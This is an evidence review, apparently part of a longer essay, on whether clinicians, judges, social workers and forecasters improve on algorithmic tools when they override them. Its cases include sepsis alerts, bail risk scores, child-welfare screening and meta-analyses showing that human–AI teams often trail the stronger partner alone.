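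The Epic model was clearly worse than its maker claimed, and the complaint matched a real flaw, since seven in eight alerts were false even before the pandemic. But there is no sign that the nurses had noticed the leakage, and people can find alerts excessive without having a view on the model behind them. Singh had a more specific doubt, about a vendor's unverified claims, and it led to a test that could have proved it wrong.

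Neither Michigan study of the first version compared patients' outcomes with the alerts on and off, so it is unknown whether ignoring them avoided harm there. The 2021 validation allows a rough estimate. If staff had ignored every alert during the ten months it covered, they would have missed at most 183 chances to treat a late case sooner and avoided about 6,100 evaluations of patients who didn't have sepsis. Some of those evaluations would presumably have led to unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital could reasonably switch such a model off if it is short of nurses, or keep it if it has a dedicated sepsis team.

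*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023. The Michigan results were two years old by then, so the figure is poor evidence that staff distrusted the model before those results came out. The article also attributes the low rate to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings.

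### Other hospitals and a newer version

Distrust of the same model can be right in one hospital and much less so in another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model's first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness in very sick people. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures that Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained from the researchers and reported in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

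Patel and colleagues found 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools. Only three tested the sepsis model, covering 11 sites, and their pooled AUC was 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. Epic's index for end-of-life care also fell short, at 0.76 against the company's 0.89. But the deterioration index, which predicts deaths on the ward and unplanned transfers to intensive care, scored 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. A doctor who distrusted all of Epic's tools because of the sepsis model would have been wrong about the deterioration index.

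Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and its current sepsis model is better. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had tuned it. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Version 2 had mostly fixed the flaw that made the first version nearly useless to an attentive doctor.

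Dutta and colleagues reached a similar result with a locally trained copy at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Removing the scores that followed a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference. But under the definition that gave 0.89, keeping only the scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUC to 0.75, so the newer model's performance may still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

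False alerts also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of version 2's alerts were correct at the four health systems. These figures may slightly understate the model's value because the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis, the patient did not count as a case, and an alert that might have helped them was counted as false.

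As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used version 2 for live predictions, while more than 100 still used the original. A nurse's scepticism about "the Epic alert" could therefore be well founded or out of date, depending on which version the hospital runs.

### Watson for Oncology and mammography

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents about the system in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018). IBM and its partner, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had trained it on a small number of invented patients, and its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists. For a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, it suggested a drug combination that included bevacizumab, which carries a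 warning about haemorrhage. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital could not use the system for most cases.

The company's own documents show that doctors distrusted the model before those documents became public. The doctors' reason also fits the flaw, since advice based on a few specialists and imaginary patients is likely to suit many real patients badly. The evidence of harm is weaker. The cancer centre said it believed the bevacizumab example came from testing and did not involve a real patient, so the example doesn't show an oncologist stopping a dangerous treatment.

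Studies that measured how often Watson's recommendations matched doctors' could not show whether clinicians were right to distrust it. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) reported 93 percent agreement with a panel of specialists in India on 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement is reassuring only if the panel was right, and where the two disagreed, nobody knew which choice would have been better for the patient.

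The consequences of computer-aided detection in mammography are better documented. The software marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for the radiologist to check again. American regulators approved it in 1998, and it spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for it. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), compared results at seven facilities before and after they adopted it. Radiologists correctly cleared 87.2 percent of healthy women after adoption, down from 90.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

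*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) used later data on digital images and found no gain in accuracy from the detection software. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

A radiologist who disregarded the software's marks would probably have spared some women a needless biopsy. This is stronger evidence of avoided harm than the Epic or Watson cases offer, but there is little evidence that radiologists distrusted the software beforehand. Both studies measured what happened when radiologists had the software, without recording who doubted it or why, and the rise in biopsies suggests that many took its marks seriously.

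### A disappointing model that still seemed to help

A vendor's sepsis model also fell short of the vendor's figures in two emergency departments of a large children's health system, but following it seems to have been the better policy there. When the score crossed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians called a short team meeting about the patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares 741 sepsis cases from before the alert was introduced with 1,114 from afterwards. The average time to the first dose of fluid fell by about 17 minutes. Antibiotics came about ten minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

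Deaths within 30 days fell from 6 percent of sepsis cases to just under 5 percent, which could have been chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have improved care. But the best available estimate is that the alert did some good, so a nurse who ignored it because the vendor had overstated its accuracy would probably have made the wrong decision.

### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* summarises a two-year study of the system at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia. TREWS flagged nearly 32,000 cases. Clinicians evaluated almost 90 percent of them and confirmed 38 percent as sepsis. Of the 9,805 sepsis cases researchers later identified, the system had caught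 82 percent.

Clinicians looked into nearly nine in ten TREWS alerts, while staff at one health system acknowledged about one in eight of Epic's. The two figures come from different hospitals and measure slightly different things, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians simply dislike algorithms. TREWS showed its users which factors had triggered an alert, and its developers had worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes as a major reason for its success. TREWS also seems to have raised fewer false alarms, which alone may explain its success.

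Patients with sepsis did better when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Their median time to a first antibiotic order was almost two hours shorter than for patients whose alert was dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that prompt confirmation was also associated with in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, and treats the result as rare evidence that such an alert can improve outcomes.

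That may be so, but clinicians, rather than random assignment, determined which alerts received a prompt response, partly based on what they saw at the bedside. Suppose one patient has a high fever, falling blood pressure and an obvious infection, while another is confused and has an ambiguous scan. A doctor is likely to confirm the first patient's alert at once, and would probably have ordered antibiotics quickly without it. The confused patient waits longer and may do worse because the illness is harder to diagnose and treat. Differences between wards could produce the same pattern, since staff on a quiet ward have more time to answer alerts and look after patients.

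The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but only using what the record contained. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because clinicians may respond fastest to patients who look close to death, which would make the prompt group sicker from the start. To measure the alert's effect, a hospital would have to show it for randomly chosen patients and hide it for the rest. Given the result, it is risky to assume that dismissing an alert is harmless, but how many deaths the system prevented remains unknown.

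### What clinicians could see

Clinicians know when they began to suspect sepsis, but Epic's development data used the moment of treatment as its onset. An alert that coincided with treatment therefore looked on time, though it was late for the doctor who had just ordered the antibiotics. Even Sepsis-3, the definition of onset that many researchers now use, comes later than clinicians say they would act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis is presumably easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward, where version 2 of Epic's model did alert before clinicians placed their orders.

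Clinicians also see alerts one at a time, while most validations count hospital stays. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned it to their patients. Counting by stay takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores earlier false alarms. By that method, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. Checking each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. The gap between the two methods was smaller,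 but in the same direction, at the four health systems that had tuned the model.

Missed cases are much harder for clinicians to notice than false alerts. Michigan's nurses could tell they were getting too many alerts, but they had no way of knowing that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because nothing appears on the screen when a score stays low. Improvement is hard to notice too. At the four health systems, with both versions set to catch 60 percent of cases, 7 to 14 percent of the first version's alerts were correct, compared with 13 to 26 percent of the new version's. A nurse who had learned to ignore the old alerts would find that most of the new ones were also false, and could easily miss that the true ones now tended to arrive hours before anyone had ordered a test.

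## Do professionals' overrides beat the algorithm in practice?

Most field data on overrides have a missing-outcomes problem, because they show what happened after the decision that was made but not what would have happened after the other one. If an algorithm would have released a defendant before trial but the judge jails them, nobody can check whether they would have come back to court. The problem doesn't affect every kind of decision, since a hospital, for example, can usually find out later which of its patients had sepsis.

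When a judge makes the opposite override and releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the outcome can be observed, but it is easy to misread. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) found that defendants whom judges released against an algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. A judge who trusted the scores completely but was willing to accept more risk would produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the judges predicted badly. The high-scoring defendants whom judges released also had fewer prior arrests than those who stayed in jail, and were less likely to be homeless or to face a violent charge, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed defendants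 would have done.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The study covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's pretrial agency gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

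The law allows these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence ("misconduct" in the study). They can't justify a less accurate override by appealing to another value, as the Virginia judges who showed mercy to young offenders could. This makes bail an unusually good setting for measuring accuracy.

Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Holding the release rate fixed removes the effect of strictness. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but uses a different cutoff for release, has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

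The algorithm recommended release for 84.5 percent of defendants. To know how that policy would have turned out, the researchers needed the misconduct rate of that whole group, but the outcomes were missing for the people judges had jailed. They estimated the rate using differences between judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so a defendant's judge depends on who is on duty, and judges on comparable shifts see much the same mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone the algorithm would release, so the people they release behave much like the group as a whole. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of those released, drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. They repeated this at other score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct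 rate at every release rate the judges used. Without the quasi-random assignment, the same data would be compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. The result does not depend much on the straight line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The result also changed little when they counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges were not simply focusing on the most serious crimes.

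Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than a lottery would have done. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be close to 40 percent. They estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9 percent of those the judges did release. They conclude that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. That is true of the rate per released defendant, but total misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants because more people would be released.

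The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, since their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, with a smaller gap between their release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct.

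### What separated the good judges from the rest

The estimate for any single judge was not very precise, so the researchers split the judges into two groups. Those with at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm went into a low-skill group, and everyone else went into a high-skill group. Compared with the algorithm, misconduct was 1.5 points lower for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the low-skill group.

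The two groups of judges had similar experience, politics and legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but the outputs that high-skill judges rejected were more often wrong.

Angelova and colleagues modeled the habits of high-skill and low-skill judges separately, predicting whom each group would release from facts the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, but the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual habits.

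Some of what they added came from private information in the written report that judges received before each hearing, such as the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The low-skill judges were harsher than their colleagues on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which strongly predicted misconduct. They were more lenient on people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to the community, which did predict it. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, and the high-skill group gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

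The low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case before them. Sometimes a judge saw a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. This is the kind of noise Kahneman and his co-authors describe, though a judge would probably experience it as caution.

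Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill group's better results. Its members were less likely to set money bail and more likely to order supervision, drug treatment or no contact with the victim. If supervision and treatment prevent some misconduct, these judges would have had better results than the algorithm even if both had released the same people. In that case, an agency could get part of the benefit by attaching the same conditions to the algorithm's recommendations.

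### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

The evidence for overrides is more favourable in child protection. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send to an investigator ("screen in"). Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each family from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will end up in foster care, it shows a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the family out.

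For more than a year, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool's scores left out parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Researchers could hardly have run this test on purpose, because no ethics board would let them give false scores to a child-abuse hotline.

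Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about as likely to screen it in whether or not the tool showed a high score, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Later investigations, by staff who hadn't seen the scores, supported the workers' judgment. Of the 11-to-15 reports that workers sent for investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones, compared with 15 percent of the others.

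Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They screened out 43 percent of the families that the tool had wrongly flagged as mandatory, not much more than the 34 percent they screened out among all flagged families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could open the family's records themselves and had learned to read them before the tool existed. A worker who looked up a family's history could see the entries that the software had counted as zero. However, the study's "true" score is only the one the tool would have given if it had worked. The study therefore shows that people can notice when a tool has malfunctioned, but not that they would outperform the same tool when it is working properly.

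### The dispute over race

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had let the Allegheny tool decide alone, screening in every child with a score of at least 15. The screen-in rates of Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with the actual difference of 9 points when workers made the decisions.

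Shortly before the paper's presentation, county staff told the researchers that their data contained errors, including mistakes in the numbers that identified individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with data from the county:

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
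|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The finding on race held up after the data were corrected, but the tool went from 4.5 points more accurate than the workers to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Even with correct data, missing outcomes make this comparison fragile. Screening a child out makes foster care less likely and another report more likely, so the decision changes the outcome used to judge it.

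Part of the racial gap may come from the choice of cut-off. In the corrected data, the hypothetical tool screens in about 59 percent of these children and the workers about 47 percent, so the comparison reflects both how the tool ranks families and its higher screen-in rate. The bail study avoided this problem by fixing the release rate. In their original analysis, though, Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's at every cut-off they tried.

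It is clearer how the workers narrowed the gap. The researchers observed and interviewed 13 of them and found that they judged each report as a whole and discounted what they saw as the tool's blind spots. In GroupLens' blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker explains that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." A tool that counts old criminal records will give higher scores to groups with more of them.

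The Associated Press made the research public, reporting that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the article contained several inaccuracies, and the researchers published a response to them.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), the last two of whom helped to develop the tool, raise a more substantial objection in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared screening before and after the tool arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap between reports involving Black and white children had been 10.9 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points.

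The two results are compatible, because workers can narrow the tool's racial gap even if the tool also narrows theirs. But the size of the tool's effect on workers' racial gap is in doubt. The corrected data in the table show almost no change after the tool was introduced, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found no effect in a later version of the hotline study. Rittenhouse and colleagues use a longer period and count reports instead of children, which may explain some of the disagreement. Their yearly figures also show the overall gap widening again after the initial drop.

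Their clearest result is for families with the highest scores, where the racial gap shrank by 6 points, or about 65 percent, and stayed smaller. For most of these families, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen them out. So making overrides somewhat harder in the riskiest cases seems to have narrowed the gap, although removing workers' discretion altogether might have widened it.

### A trial with outcomes for every child

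Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, largely avoided the missing-outcomes problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county that used a similar score. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate, and could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random.

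When teams had the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from following the score. The score summarised a family's history but didn't include the new allegation. Seeing that history as a single number may have left teams more time to discuss what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes showed that workers were unsure.

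The trial is good evidence that the score helped the workers. It is harder to tell whether the workers improved on the score, because the law did not allow the algorithm alone to decide for any group of families. Grimon and Mills estimated how families would have fared under the algorithm alone, and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better.

### Hiring tests and sales forecasts

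Employers face the missing-outcomes problem too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against its recommendations. They compared managers who had similar applicant pools but made exceptions at different rates. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who made more exceptions made worse hires. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they noticed something valuable in the interview, those who made more of them should have hired at least as well. The study can't rule out that some individual exceptions were excellent.

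Overrides are easier to study in sales forecasting because every forecast can later be compared with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust the numbers that software produced. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A planner who cuts a forecast in half presumably knows something specific, such as that a big customer has left, whereas one who raises it by 3 percent may just be tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

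### What the better overrides had in common

Helpful overrides usually relied on a specific fact that the tool lacked and that bore directly on the outcome. The hotline workers had the family's actual records, and the Colorado teams had that morning's allegation. These facts resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example, though they are less decisive. The low-skill judges also had information the tool lacked, but they used it badly.

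The frequency of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Managers who overrode the hiring test more often did worse, but the good and bad bail judges overrode their algorithm at about the same rate. A limit like Virginia's 15 percent would have restricted both groups of judges equally. It would make more sense to ask what each override was based on and, where outcomes are available, to track how each person's overrides turn out.

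Working conditions may also explain some of the difference between the courts and the hotlines. The bail judges generally decided alone, from a report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. Allegheny's workers could look up the original records, and the Colorado teams had to talk until everyone agreed. But no study varied these conditions while keeping the job the same, and the outcomes differ too much to say that social workers are better at overriding than judges.

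All of these professionals were overriding weak tools. The bail algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and the number of pending charges. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. The child-welfare scores came from statistical models of administrative records, with an AUC of 0.72 in Allegheny and 0.76 in Colorado. The Colorado model could not use the text of the allegation. A current AI model could read that text, along with the pretrial officer's notes on a defendant's mental health. Much of the private information behind the successful overrides was therefore private only because the tools of the time couldn't read it.

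## What happens to joint performance once the AI is better alone?

Large language models now do better than doctors on many tests of diagnostic reasoning. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 76 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department to two attending physicians and to o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. Each listed the likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and they could rarely tell.

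At triage, when the record contains the least information, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 percent of cases. The better of the two physicians did so in 55.3 percent and the other in 50.0 percent. By admission, the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients out of 76.

The physicians and the model worked only from text, so nobody could examine the patient or hear how much pain they were in. The task was also narrower than some headlines suggested. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that it was second-opinion diagnosis, not real-time decision-making. Brodeur cautions in Angelo (2026), *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests. But OpenAI has since replaced o1 several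 times, so AI's lead over physicians has probably grown.

An earlier trial had shown that giving doctors a better diagnostician doesn't necessarily make them better at diagnosis. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians diagnose six written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, physicians scored 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but this ordering has turned out to be common.

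### Synergy and how to measure it

Human–AI synergy means joint performance better than that of either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

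g = J × (team's average − average of whoever did better alone) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a correction slightly below 1 (about 0.98 with 40 participants), needed because small samples tend to exaggerate this kind of effect. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the team averages 5 points less than the better solo performer, g is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

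Average synergy was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so an organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, working together produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but where the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

The teams did beat people working without AI, by 0.64. So a hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor, for legal or other reasons, still has good grounds for giving the doctor the AI's advice. The loss matters to a hospital that could let the AI decide.

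These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most tested older kinds of AI on choices between fixed options. Their results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Separating the tasks by whether humans or AI did better alone is more informative. It also suggests what to expect as AI improves, since tasks will keep moving from the group where humans do better to the group where AI does.

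### Hotel reviews and birds

One set of experiments shows the split especially clearly because it used the same design, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, so overrides could help only if people were more than about 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. On the bird task, overrides raised accuracy from 73 to 90 percent, which means people corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, overrides lowered accuracy.

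Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That seems right, but there may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI only needs to accept its occasional good suggestion, while a person who is worse has to abandon their own opinion most of the time to match it, which people don't like doing.

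The hotel review results don't show that a lot of human knowledge went unused. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 88 percent of the time. But choosing perfectly between the AI and a coin flip, which provides no information about hotels, would give about 86 percent.

### Newer models

Two years later, the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), which addresses the objection that the AI in the earlier experiments was primitive. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract 1,955 effects from 420 of them. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

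The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies and found effects in the same direction, so the 2024 result is hard to attribute to old technology.

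The 2024 analysis also found a possible exception for creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, where the estimate was positive (0.19) but could have been due to chance. In the newer data, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

Several medical studies show this gap. The first three rows below come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The others come from *RareLens* (2026), which tested a model for rare diseases; *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026); and *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the share of the AI's lead that doctors made up by using it.

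| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Managing five written cases, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosing 302 published cases, Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Rare diseases, end to end | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |
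| Middle-ear images | 64.1% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 84% |

Doctors using the AI captured anywhere from almost none to almost all of its advantage, so involving a doctor does not reduce performance by a fixed amount. But doctors with the AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the six comparisons. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a randomised trial of AI as a first or second opinion.

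A stronger model did not remove the problem either. In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American doctors to write management plans for cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, in a randomised study added to their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*. Doctors assigned GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but worse ones than the leading models wrote by themselves. Those who used a chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out good recommendations it had given them.

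The same study has perhaps the best evidence that doctors still have something to add. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. Anyone could follow this procedure, unlike that of the perfect judge of hotel reviews. The scoring rewards completeness, which favours a combined plan, but it also penalises inappropriate recommendations. But the study doesn't show that the combined plans would beat GPT-5.4 when somebody prompts it well, which is the comparison a hospital would care about.

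### Which advice doctors turn down

The dermatology study shows which decisions account for the lost accuracy. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, look at an AI's answer and its cited sources, and then answer again. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physicians kept the right answer in 31.

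By either measure they used good judgment about 64 percent of the time, which is much better than following or ignoring the AI blindly. But they answered only 141 of those 219 disagreements correctly, and would have answered 171 correctly if they had always accepted the AI's advice. Because the AI was so accurate, they had many more chances to reject good advice than bad.

Part of the reason may be that people don't notice how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet on average those with the AI did no better than those without it. They gave its predictions some weight, but too little. They also treated the AI's reading and their own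 as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same information. This did the most damage when the AI was unsure.

A radiologist in that position is a bit like someone who feels more certain of a story after reading it in two newspapers, unaware that both copied it from the same agency.

### The rejected recommendations in the middle-ear study

Yi and colleagues had 13 clinicians (three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents) diagnose 100 images of eardrums, then diagnose the same images three months later with the AI's answer in front of them. Their original diagnosis had differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these, and 95.9 percent of those final diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7 percent of those were right.

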